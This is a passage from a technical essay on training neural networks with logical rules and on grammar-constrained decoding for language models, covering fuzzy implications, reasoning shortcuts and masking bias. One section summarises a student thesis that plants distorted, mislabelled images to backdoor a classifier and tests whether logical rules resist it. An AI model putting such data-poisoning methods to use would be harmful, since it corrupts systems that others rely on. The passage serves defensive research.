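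In the LTN test, the network only identifies the digits, and the researchers check whether the digits' sum is correct. The network therefore learns to recognize digits during training, while addition remains outside it. The result is good evidence that a rule can replace missing labels, but not much evidence about whether a network can learn a rule about its own outputs.

### Two ways to satisfy an implication

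Many useful rules have the form "if A, then B". Take the rule that a self-driving car must brake if there is a person in the road. Let a be the truth value that the network gives to "there is a person" and b the value it gives to "the car brakes". With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the Reichenbach formula gives

1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

The derivative with respect to the conclusion b is a, or 0.9, and with respect to the premise a it is b − 1, or −0.8. Training to increase the rule's truth therefore raises the value for braking but lowers the value for a person almost as strongly.

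Now suppose the network is much less sure that there is a person, so a = 0.3 and b is still 0.2. The rule's truth is already 0.76. The derivative for the conclusion falls to 0.3, while the derivative for the premise stays at −0.8. Training now pushes the premise down nearly three times as hard as it pushes the conclusion up.

If a and b are free numbers and training follows these slopes in very small steps, the quantity a² − (1 − b)² stays constant. From the first starting point, b reaches 1 by the time a has fallen to 0.41. From the second, a reaches 0 when b has risen only to 0.26, which makes the rule completely true even though the car does not brake.

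In a real network, training on labelled pictures of people also pushes the premise's degree of truth back up. Lowering it is the right correction when the road is empty, but the rule alone provides no way to distinguish an empty road from a person the network has barely detected.

Both corrections correspond to valid steps in classical logic: modus ponens (concluding B from A and "if A, then B") and modus tollens (concluding "not A" from "not B" and the same rule). *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) recommends the Reichenbach implication partly because its derivatives match these inference rules. They raise the conclusion's degree of truth in proportion to how true the premise is, and lower the premise's in proportion to how false the conclusion is.

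However, modus tollens often dominates the gradient. If a rule covers every object in a picture, most objects will satisfy neither the premise nor the conclusion. When a and b are both 0.1, the derivative is −0.9 with respect to the premise a and only 0.1 with respect to the conclusion b. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) reports a strong imbalance of this kind across fuzzy implications and introduces a new family, the sigmoidal implications, to reduce it.

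They also worked through a more complicated rule, that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. Their hypothetical network is fairly sure that one object is a chair (0.9) and that a second object is part of it (0.95), but gives "cushion" only 0.5 for the second object. Raising the value for "cushion" increases the rule's truth the most, with a derivative of 0.77, and a human teacher would probably recommend the same change. But the derivatives for "chair" and "part of" are −0.43 and −0.40, so the same training step also lowers the network's confidence in two observations that may well be correct.

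Rewriting the rule as "if the car does not brake, there is no person" makes no difference. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) proves that a large class of implications, including Reichenbach's, gives a rule and its contrapositive the same degree of truth. Semantic loss has the same problem, because for two independent outputs the probability of satisfying "if A, then B" is also 1 − a + ab. Taking the negative logarithm multiplies both derivatives by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

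Other implications divide the pressure differently. In this table, each pair of slopes gives the conclusion first and then the premise.

| Implication | Formula | Truth and slopes at a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | Truth and slopes at a = 0.3, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | 0.28 (0.9, −0.8) | 0.76 (0.3, −0.8) |
| Kleene–Dienes | max(1 − a, b) | 0.20 (1, 0) | 0.70 (0, −1) |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + b, 1) | 0.30 (1, −1) | 0.90 (1, −1) |
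| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.20 (1, 0) | 0.20 (1, 0) |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | 0.22 (1.11, −0.25) | 0.67 (3.33, −2.22) |

The Gödel implication never lowers the premise, but it pushes up the conclusion at full strength even when the premise is probably false, so the car would learn to brake when no one is there.

Developers can also add rules that penalize the network for denying the premise. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) extends LTNs, which treat data as an unordered collection, so that formulas can refer to positions in time, in a sequence or in a graph. It can express a rule such as "for every two consecutive frames, if the first is complete, so is the second". In the paper's example, a handwritten digit gradually appears in a video, and "complete" means that the whole digit is visible.

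A network could satisfy that rule by never classifying a frame as complete. Rinaldi and Serafini's example penalizes this with a second formula, which requires the first frame of such a video to be incomplete and the last to be complete. Both formulas apply only to videos that the network itself classifies as showing a digit appearing, so it could still satisfy them by misclassifying the video. Labels for whole videos are meant to prevent this. The paper presents the example as a tutorial, so it shows what developers can express in the new language, but not how much the rules improve a network's behaviour.

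### Gradients that miss part of a rule

Gödel logic defines "and" as the minimum, so two requirements with truth values of 0.1 and 0.2 have a combined value of 0.1. Raising the second value to 1.0 leaves the result at 0.1, so the improvement doesn't reduce the training loss. Researchers call a conjunction shadow-lifting if improving any one part always improves the whole. Multiplication has this property for values above zero, and so does DL2's addition of losses.

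When "for all" is computed as a minimum, only the single worst example receives a gradient. van Krieken and colleagues illustrate the problem with the rule that all ravens are black and a raven that has been painted red. If the network correctly reports a red raven, the entire gradient goes to this example, and training pushes the network away from the correct answer.

Łukasiewicz logic has a more serious problem. Its "and" adds the truth values of n examples, subtracts n − 1, and replaces any negative result with zero. For ten examples, the result is above zero only if the average truth value exceeds 0.9. Below that average, the gradient is zero and the rule has no effect on training. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that the gradient is non-zero for only one in n! of the possible inputs, which is one in 3,628,800 for ten examples.

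Multiplying many truth values has a different drawback, because the product soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each example's gradient becomes 1 divided by its own truth value, whatever the others are. The ordinary classification loss treats correct labels the same way. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* found this log-product the most effective version of "for all".

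### Equivalent formulas with different scores

Unlike semantic loss, most differentiable logics can give different values to two formulas with the same meaning. For example, the exactly-one rule can be written as "at least one is on, and no two are on together" or as "only A, or only B, or only C". If A, B and C have values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, product logic gives the first version a truth value of 0.526 and the second 0.433. Semantic loss uses 0.488 for both.

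Repeating a statement can also change the result. In DL2, writing a speed limit twice doubles its loss. In product logic, joining a statement of value 0.6 to itself with "and" gives 0.36.

In an example of "for all" from Badreddine and colleagues, three objects have truth values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 for some property, and a rule requires the property only of the second and third. If the software skips the first object, the average is 0.75. If the developer instead writes "for every object, if the rule applies to it, then it has the property", the statement counts as completely true for the first object and the average rises to 0.83. With 98 irrelevant objects instead of one, it would be 0.995. A high satisfaction level may therefore reflect little more than how rarely a rule applies.

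No choice of "and" removes this dependence entirely. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no conjunction can be shadow-lifting and also unaffected by both repetition and grouping. A conjunction is unaffected by grouping if "(X and Y) and Z" has the same value as "X and (Y and Z)". Gödel's minimum is unaffected by repetition and grouping but is not shadow-lifting. Multiplication and DL2's addition are shadow-lifting but sensitive to repetition. The conjunction that Varnai and Dimarogonas developed for STL, a logic of signals over time, is sensitive to grouping.

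The theorem does not apply to semantic loss because semantic loss computes the value of "X and Y" using the outputs the two formulas share, not just the values of X and Y. Accounting for these shared outputs is also why it can require so much computation.

In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) checked the properties of seven logics with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They found errors in published work, including their own. For example, they had assumed without proof that their fuzzy scores for comparisons always stayed between 0 and 1. They also completed the proof that the STL conjunction is shadow-lifting, which the original paper had only sketched. Of the seven logics, they consider product logic and DL2 the most promising for combining useful gradients with a proper theory of proof.

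Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose a compromise called QLL. As in DL2, lower values are truer, but they can fall below zero. For two values x and y, "and" is

(1/p) × log(e^(px) + e^(py)),

which is a smooth version of the larger value. With values of 2 and 1 and p = 2, the worse one receives 88% of the gradient and the other 12%, so training concentrates on the worse violation without ignoring the other. Grouping has no effect. Repeating a formula adds only the constant (log 2)/p, and since a constant has no gradient, training on a single rule is the same whether a developer writes it once or twice. Repetition inside a longer formula still gives a statement extra weight.

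### What the comparisons found

In the original DL2 experiments, how much DL2 helped depended heavily on whether the network could already learn the rule from the data. According to Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, a network trained on pictures of clothing without any rule already satisfied one robustness constraint 94.5% of the time, and DL2 raised this to 98.36%. Another constraint limited how fast the output could change as the input changed. Ordinary training satisfied it only 5.62% of the time, and DL2 raised this to 99.78%.

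The 2023 comparison used harder conditions, with fewer training pictures and 10% of the labels wrong. One rule concerned similar classes. For example, a network that gives "car" a probability of at least 10% must give "truck" at least as high a probability as "dog". Flinkow and colleagues changed only the translation of the implication between the fuzzy logics.

| Implication used in training | Clothing: labels correct | Clothing: rule obeyed | CIFAR-10 photographs: labels correct | CIFAR-10 photographs: rule obeyed |
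|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 77.55% | 84.31% | 79.06% | 48.65% |
| DL2 | 77.88% | 89.15% | 78.55% | 52.21% |
| Gödel | 63.46% | 91.30% | 77.65% | 81.56% |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.64% | 97.28% | 76.06% | 87.75% |
| Goguen | 67.25% | 95.54% | 74.83% | 88.67% |
| Reichenbach | 76.79% | 92.56% | 79.14% | 80.51% |
| Reichenbach, on squared values | 76.88% | 95.94% | 78.31% | 90.74% |

On the clothing pictures, the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Goguen implications improved constraint satisfaction but lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points. The Reichenbach versions lowered it by less than one point. The version on squared values did best overall, but its slope is especially steep for the premise. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the slope is −1.83 for the premise and 0.34 for the conclusion. A network satisfies the rule about cars whenever it gives "car" less than a tenth, so some of the gain may come from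 giving the premise a low value.

The operators' gradient properties only roughly predicted the results. On a rule about groups of traffic signs, Łukasiewicz's "and" achieved the highest constraint satisfaction, 78.43%, although it is not shadow-lifting and its gradient often vanishes. The product reached 77.56% and DL2 77.25%, compared with 49.97% for training without the rule. The multiplier on the logical loss also had a large effect. Flinkow and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10 for every logic and warn that, with a poorly chosen value, an operator that should do badly can beat one that should do well.

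These tests checked the rule only on particular pictures. The 2026 study by Flinkow and colleagues also tested whether a rule held for every slightly altered version of a picture. During training, an automated attack searched for the alteration that broke the rule most badly, and the network learned from it. The researchers then tested each trained network with another attack and with Marabou, a program that can prove that no violation exists within the permitted range of alterations. The results below are averages over five runs on handwritten digits, with the rule that the correct digit must keep the highest score.

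| Logic used in training | Labels correct | Attack found no violation | Proved free of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% |

The attack finds few violations in the network trained with product logic, yet Marabou found one near almost every picture it checked and ran out of time on only 0.5% of them. This is probably because the attack follows the gradient of the logical loss. In fuzzy logics and DL2, that gradient is zero wherever the network satisfies the rule, so an attack that starts from a picture where the rule holds has no direction to follow. Training has the same weakness because it relies on the attack to find violations.

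The connectives seem to be only part of the explanation, because the methods also differed on a simpler rule with no "and" or "or", which required the correct digit's score to stay above a fixed threshold. Marabou proved that this rule held for 93.4% of pictures with QLL and the same share with STL, but only 24.2% with DL2. The main difference is that DL2's loss is zero once the score passes the threshold, while the other two continue to reward a wider margin. Semantic loss also fades as a network comes to satisfy a rule, so it may share DL2's weakness, though the study did not test it.

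With a rule against confusing clothing with footwear, QLL gave proofs for 87.2% of pictures, compared with 31.0% for DL2 and 19.0% for a network trained without the rule. QLL reached only 14.7% on pictures of dice, where the network had to report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. DL2 and the fuzzy logics scored between 2.9% and 5.9% on the dice, slightly below the 6.2% for a network trained without the rule.

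The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 percentage points on QLL's 46.0%. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as demonstrations on small networks, and they have not proved any bound that would let a developer infer from a low logical loss that a network obeys the rule.

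## Satisfying the rule with the wrong concepts

A network can obey its rule on every training example, predict every label correctly and still have learned concepts its developers did not intend. This can happen when the rule uses concepts that nobody has labelled. For example, a driving system's rule for stopping may refer to pedestrians and red lights, while its training data records only whether the car should stop. In many neurosymbolic systems, a neural network estimates the concepts and a logical step derives the label from them. Training compares only the label with the data, so the network has to learn what "pedestrian" means from the stopping labels alone.

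*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a neuro-symbolic system predicts labels accurately and in line with the rule but gives the concepts the wrong meaning. The networks that swapped 0 and 1 in van Krieken and colleagues' test had learned such a shortcut.

### Four digits and two sums

The smallest example from Marconato and colleagues has two training items: a handwritten 4 and 5 labeled 9, and a handwritten 3 and 2 labeled 5. The rule is that the label equals the sum of the digits. The correct reading satisfies it, but so does reading the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

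The first pair can be any two digits that add up to 9, which gives ten possibilities, and the second can be any two that add up to 5, which gives six. So 60 readings fit the data with zero loss, and 59 of them are wrong. More pictures of the same two pairs would not rule out any of the wrong readings.

Adding a pair of 5s with the label 10 helps because it forces the network to read the 5 correctly, and therefore the 4 as well. Adding a 5 and a 3 with the label 8 then does the same for the 3 and the 2. The full digit-addition task, which includes every pair, has no shortcuts if a single network reads each picture separately, because each pair of identical digits has a different sum. A network that reads both pictures at once can still report the digits in the wrong order, since the order does not affect the sum.

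The network's design matters more when the rule is looser. If the label indicates only whether two pictured binary digits differ, a network that processes both pictures together has 15 possible shortcuts, while one that processes them separately has only one, which is to swap 0 and 1.

### Two reasons to stop

In the driving example, the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Because either is enough, a network that labels every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian still makes the car stop at exactly the right moments. So does a network that labels both as red lights.

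More data cannot fix this, unlike in the digit example. Even if the training set contains every combination of lights and pedestrians, the correct and incorrect readings give the same labels. The rule is accurate and the data contain no errors, but the label "stop" is the same for either reason. A label with a different value for each combination would remove the ambiguity.

Changing the type of logic does not help either. Marconato and colleagues show that if a system can consistently misread one concept as another and still get every label right, the same misreading also gets every label right in all the main designs, including semantic loss and LTNs. They say it is hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but researchers have found them repeatedly in standard benchmarks.

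### Making a rule true by denying its premise

Trivial satisfaction is a different failure. A network can make "if A, then B" true by never reporting A, so it does not have to learn B. Li and colleagues described this problem in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2023). It arises naturally from training on implications because the gradient usually lowers the predicted truth value of A as well as raising that of B.

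In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) adapted a test from that work. They removed the label from every 6 in a set of handwritten digits and instead supplied the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. They compared their own method, differentiable logic programming, with several existing systems, including DeepStochLog, which combines neural networks with probabilistic grammars.

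| Training method | All digits: correct | Upside-down 6s: not called 9 | Upright 6s: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| LTN | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 83.5% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Differentiable logic programming | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

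When trained without the rule, the network classified two-thirds of the upside-down 6s as 9s, which is what they look like. Semantic loss reduced this to zero. The rule then held for every 6 in the test, although the network recognised none of them. Training on the rule had removed a correct observation about their shape without teaching the missing concept.

Li and colleagues designed their method to prevent this, but it failed too, although on another team's version of the task. Differentiable logic programming taught the network to recognise 6s but made it much less likely to call an upside-down 6 a 9, so it seems to have satisfied the rule partly in the trivial way. When the researchers hid the 9s instead, the method recognised only 65.6% of them, compared with 96.2% for DeepStochLog. On a second collection of handwriting, neither system recognised more than 57% of the examples of the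 missing digit in either version of the test.

### Checking a rule set for shortcuts

Developers can look for reasoning shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the search as a problem of counting the ways to assign meanings to a network's outputs without breaking the rules. In its first example, four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The rules are that the first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. If each number is used once, eight assignments satisfy these rules, and the seven unintended ones are shortcuts.

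A simple check for shortcuts is to swap two meanings and see whether the rules still hold. Here, exchanging 1 and 2 leaves both sums at 3, so there is a shortcut. A rule set has the discrimination property if no such swap turns one valid assignment into another. Takemura and colleagues prove that a rule set must have this property to avoid shortcuts when outputs and meanings correspond one to one.

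However, passing this check is not sufficient. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2. The rules require the second to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks a rule, so this rule set passes the check. But it still allows (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) as well as the intended (0, 1, 2), because moving all three numbers the same distance round the circle breaks no rule.

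Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One alternative assignment is enough to show that a shortcut exists, and it is quick to verify, but showing that there are none requires ruling out every alternative. In the worst case, this is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and no known method is fast for every rule set.

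I don't think this should discourage developers, because a worst-case result is a poor guide to the rules they actually have. On eight benchmark tasks, some with as many as 21 outputs, a standard solver took about half a second or less, though it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts and the researchers had simplified several of the tasks. The counterexample is a better guide to practice. A developer who looks only for pairs of interchangeable concepts can miss a shortcut, so the full search is worth running. If it finds no shortcuts, only one reading fits the rules, though training may still fail to find that reading.

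### What fixes the meaning, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, for example by marking which pictures contain pedestrians. In the puzzle with eight assignments, a label for the first output leaves two possibilities, and a label for the second leaves one. But Marconato and colleagues warn that a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still misread the others. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

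The method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) needs far fewer labels. Its network maps each picture to a point in an abstract space, where similar pictures should lie close together. A labelled picture of each concept serves as a reference point, called a prototype. The closer a new picture lies to a concept's prototype, the higher the probability the network gives that the picture shows that concept. Training still uses the rule, but the rule's corrections now also depend on which labelled examples a picture resembles.

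The experiment used a digit-addition task with only some of the possible digit pairs. The table gives the F1 score for recognising individual digits. Two of the alternatives, reconstruction and an entropy penalty, need no concept labels. Reconstruction penalises a network if its concepts do not contain enough information to redraw the picture, and the entropy penalty encourages it to use all the digits.

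| Remedy | Semantic loss | LTN | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All three of these together | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pretraining on one labelled picture per digit, plus altered copies | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Prototypes from one labelled picture per digit | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

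Prototypes did well with all three systems, and the comparison with pretraining suggests that how a network uses its few labels matters a great deal. But the method depends on having a labelled example of each concept. On a task with coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's score from 0.25 to 0.94, but only to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example and 0.42 when two had none.

The improvement was small on real driving pictures. Andolfi and Giunchiglia used 126 pictures, each annotated for 21 concepts, and the score rose from 0.08 to 0.16. Prototypes work best when pictures of the same concept look alike, which is probably much less true of street scenes than of digits.

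Adding a constraint can also remove shortcuts, if somebody knows a suitable one. For the driving example, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that red and green lights never appear together. The network can then no longer report a pedestrian in front of a green light as a red light, provided that the training data include such scenes. Arithmetic has no further rule to add, but a developer can add a second label. In the example with 60 readings, labelling each pair with its product as well as its sum leaves four readings, because the network can still swap the 4 and 5, the 3 and 2, or both. A third label for which digit is larger leaves only the correct reading, but somebody has to supply all these labels.

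Takemura and colleagues automated the search for extra constraints. Their program finds a shortcut, fixes the meaning of one output to exclude it, and repeats. One or two additions were enough for each of four digit tasks. A driving task with 21 outputs needed 21 additions, one per output, which amounted to a full set of concept labels. That version of the task used only a handful of made-up examples, and a real data set might need fewer additions. The program found no complete repair for two of the eight tasks within its limit of 100 rounds.

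Differentiable logic programming instead encodes the rules in a matrix. In Takemura and Inoue's method, each row is a rule and each column is a specific statement, such as "the first picture is a 2 and the second is a 3". They use this matrix and the network's outputs to calculate how far each rule is broken, and training pushes that amount towards zero. The aim is for every violation to produce a gradient for the statements responsible.

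The researchers tested the method on the digits 0 to 4 with only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that gets all four sums right must read 0 and 1 correctly, but it can read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Accuracy on individual digits was 41.1%, about what a network would score by reading only the 0s and 1s correctly. Adding 0 + 2 to the training data rules out both misreadings, but accuracy rose only to 68.3%. It reached 99.5% after the researchers also added 0 + 3 and 0 + 4.

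With the same additions, LTN stayed at 19.1% and semantic loss reached 27.1%. A network that had learned either of the two shortcuts would still classify 0 and 1 correctly and score about 40%. These networks scored lower, so they had probably failed to fit the training data at all rather than learned a shortcut.

The rules in this method may also contain extra information. In the paper's worked example, the rule for a sum of 5 requires a 2 followed by a 3, whereas a general rule for addition would accept any two digits with that sum. Naming the digits comes close to labelling the concepts. NeurASP, a system that connects neural networks to a logic solver, scored 97.4% after the first added sum when its rules named the digits, but 41.1% with the general rule. Takemura and Inoue tested their method only on handwritten digits and say it still needs to be validated on more complex tasks.

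### When someone corrupts the training labels

An attacker can also introduce wrong meanings by planting false examples in the training data. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, Hamar (2025) asked whether semantic loss makes a network harder to corrupt. The network learned to list the attributes of animals in photographs. Some training pictures contained a subtle distortion and were labelled as an impossible animal with hooves, flippers and the ability to fly. The rules, such as "an animal with flippers can swim", were meant to stop the network from learning to associate the distortion with those labels.

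Rules that a program extracted from the data gave little protection. About 300 rules that Hamar had filtered and partly checked by hand noticeably reduced the attack's success, but its success rose again as the share of corrupted pictures increased. This is what one would expect of a soft constraint, though the evidence is modest because it comes from a student project that used one small data set and reported its results only as curves.

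### The disposition that training leaves behind

A network trained with a penalty alone can take a reasoning shortcut and still pass a removal test. Training has changed what the network is disposed to do, but this matches what was intended only under conditions like those in training. Marconato and colleagues point out that this is harmless if the network only needs to produce accurate labels under those conditions.

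Other inputs can reveal the difference. The network that reads a 2 as 4 and a 4 as 3 gets both of its training sums right, but if it sees a 2 next to a 4, a pair that never occurred in training, it answers 7 instead of 6. This failure follows from how the network learned to read the digits. How often trained-in rules fail on new inputs is an empirical question.

A new rule can expose the wrong concepts even if the pictures stay the same. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the driving network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road. Inspecting the system's explanations would not help much, because the explanation for stopping at a pedestrian would list a red light. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would cover only the output named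 "pedestrian", which may detect something else.

The most reliable way to find a shortcut is to compare the network's concepts with a sample of labelled ones. Without labels, developers can train several networks on the same task and check where they disagree. If one network reports pedestrians as red lights and another reports red lights as pedestrians, the rule and the data are not enough to determine what those concepts mean. A method called BEARS trains networks to differ in their concepts and averages their predictions, which makes the system less confident about the ambiguous ones. It needs about five to ten networks instead of one, and it reveals shortcuts but does not remove them. Agreement between networks does not rule out a shortcut, because they may all have learned the same wrong concepts.

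## Grammar-constrained decoding: forbidding tokens during generation

None of the training methods described so far guarantees that every output obeys the rule. This is a problem when another program must read a language model's output, because a single missing bracket can make the whole text unusable. Constrained decoding solves this by applying a mask at every token, so the model cannot write anything the rule forbids. The rule is usually a grammar, such as the grammar of JSON, a common format that stores data as named fields inside curly brackets.

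### How the mask works

Each token takes four steps:

1. The model reads the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.
2. A parser, a program that analyses text according to a grammar, works out which tokens could still lead to a complete, valid text.
3. The mask sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. The softmax then gives them a probability of zero and rescales the rest to add up to one.
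4. The software samples a token, appends it to the text and updates the parser.

The mask allows the special token that ends the text only when the text is already valid.

In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. If the model has written "1+2", their system forbids a second plus sign, because the sum would then contain the even number 2. It allows another 2, because "1+22" can still become the valid answer "1+221". The system can also enforce rules that ordinary grammars cannot express, such as requiring a program to use its data types consistently.

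Computing the mask is the computationally intensive part. As *GRID* (2026) explains, the naive method parses the whole text again for every candidate token at every step, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. Practical engines such as XGrammar, SynCode and Outlines instead save the parser's state and update it as the text grows.

Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that two grammars that define the same strings always produce the same mask. The wording of a grammar therefore cannot change the output, whereas in most differentiable logics the wording of a formula changes its score. A grammar's wording can still change the amount of computation. If the parser records every possible analysis of the text, one grammar for strings of a's and b's needs a constant amount of work per token, while an equivalent grammar needs an amount that grows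 with the square of the text's length.

Another complication is that grammars and language models divide text differently. A grammar is made of symbols such as numbers, keywords and brackets, while a token may be only part of a symbol. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar with the keywords "bvand", "bvor" and "bvlshr". After a model writes the tokens "b" and "v", no keyword is complete, so the parser cannot move on. A second program, the lexer, matches characters to symbols and records that all three keywords are still possible. The mask can then allow a token beginning with "a", "o" or "l" and forbid one beginning with "x". Some engines, including the one in *GrammarRL* (2026), look ahead to handle symbols that span several tokens. It can also be unclear where a symbol ends. In "1+2", the 2 may be a complete number or the start of a longer one, so the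 software must track both possibilities.

The mask acts only at inference, so it leaves the weights unchanged. While active, it indirectly affects later computations, because each token it forces becomes part of the model's input for the next step. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes the guarantee as covering what the decoder can emit, not which outputs the model makes likely.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the text ends. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model writing JSON that keeps opening brackets. The mask permits each new bracket because the model could still close them all later, but the text is invalid if generation reaches its length limit first. The paper proposes a stricter mask that forbids any token that leaves too little room to finish.

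### Masking is not the same as conditioning

With a mask, the model generates only valid texts, but usually not with the right probabilities. The natural standard is the model's own distribution over complete texts, conditioned on validity. This means discarding the invalid texts and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one.

Suppose a model generates three-bit strings, giving 0 and 1 equal probability at every position, and the rule allows only strings with exactly one 1. Each of the eight possible strings has a probability of 1/8, so conditioning on the rule gives 100, 010 and 001 a probability of 1/3 each. With a mask, the first bit can be either 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each. If it is 1, the mask forces the other two bits to be 0, so 100 has a probability of 1/2. If it is 0, the second bit can again be either, so 010 and 001 have a probability of 1/4 each. The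 mask favours 100 because it leaves the probability of a first 1 at 1/2, even though three of the four ways to continue from there would break the rule.

The error can be much larger. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) show a model completing code for PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library. The code needs a function that calculates the rank of a matrix.

| Function | Status in version 2.0 | Probability without a mask | Probability with a mask |
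|---|---|---|---|
| matrix_rank | no longer available | 57.44% | 0% |
| linalg.matrix_rank | correct replacement | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power | available, but does something else | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The mask allows the token "matrix" because "matrix_power" begins with it. It forbids "rank" only later, when the model can no longer generate the correct replacement, which starts with a different token.

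### The exact correction and its approximations

The exact correction multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the probability that the model would then complete a valid text without a mask. In the three-bit example, a first 1 leads to a valid string with probability 1/4 and a first 0 with probability 1/2. Multiplying each by the first bit's original probability of 1/2 gives 1/8 and 1/4, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. After a first 0, both choices for the second bit are equally likely to lead to a valid string, so they split the 2/3 equally and each valid string gets 1/3.

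Alpay and Senturk identify this correction as a Doob h-transform, a standard way in probability theory to condition a random process on its final outcome. Plain masking causes distortion at a step only when some permitted tokens are more likely than others to lead to a valid text. Otherwise, masking is exact and the correction changes nothing.

Semantic loss depends on the same kind of probability, which generally takes too much compute to calculate for a language model. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore estimate the probability or do without it.

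One of them is to go back and change an earlier choice. In the PyTorch example, AdapTrack detects that "rank" is unavailable and calculates that the probability of "matrix" should fall from 60.46% to 0.55%. It therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of about 0.9% and otherwise returns to that point and picks another token. On a set of completions built to cause this problem, Li and colleagues report a relative gain in accuracy of up to 360.87% over masking. On two general programming tests, the gain was at most 7.84%, which suggests that severe distortion is uncommon in ordinary code. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also uses dead ends, recording invalid openings so that it can avoid them while preserving the exact conditional probabilities.

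*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses sequential Monte Carlo to generate several texts in parallel with a mask. For a plain grammar, the software multiplies each text's weight at every step by the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens. It then duplicates texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. A three-bit string that starts with 1 loses half its weight at the second bit, because the mask removes half of the model's probability there, while one that starts with 0 loses nothing. This adjustment turns the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 into equal thirds. The result is approximate with only a few texts and improves as the number grows.

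*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) presents a method that starts from a complete valid text and repeatedly proposes another, using a mask to keep each proposal valid. It accepts or rejects each proposal based on how probable the two texts are under the model and how likely the method is to propose each from the other. With more steps, the results gradually approach the correct probabilities, so users can choose how much computation to use for greater accuracy.

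These methods need fewer attempts if they can estimate in advance which tokens lead to valid texts. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model, to imitate the language model. They combine it with the rule and calculate how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. With these estimates, sequential Monte Carlo needed significantly fewer parallel texts in their tests on function calls, sentences with required keywords and database queries.

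Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling. For each grammar, they have the language model generate 1,000 texts without a mask and record which ones are valid. A small separate network learns to predict validity from the parser's state, the lexer's state and the next token, and they use its predictions to adjust the masked probabilities. The resulting distribution was roughly four to five times closer to the correct one than with plain masking. Generation took at most 25% longer than with masking, while a comparison sampling method took up to 20 times as long. The small network does learn something about the grammar, but removing it leaves the language model unchanged.

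### What allowed mass reveals

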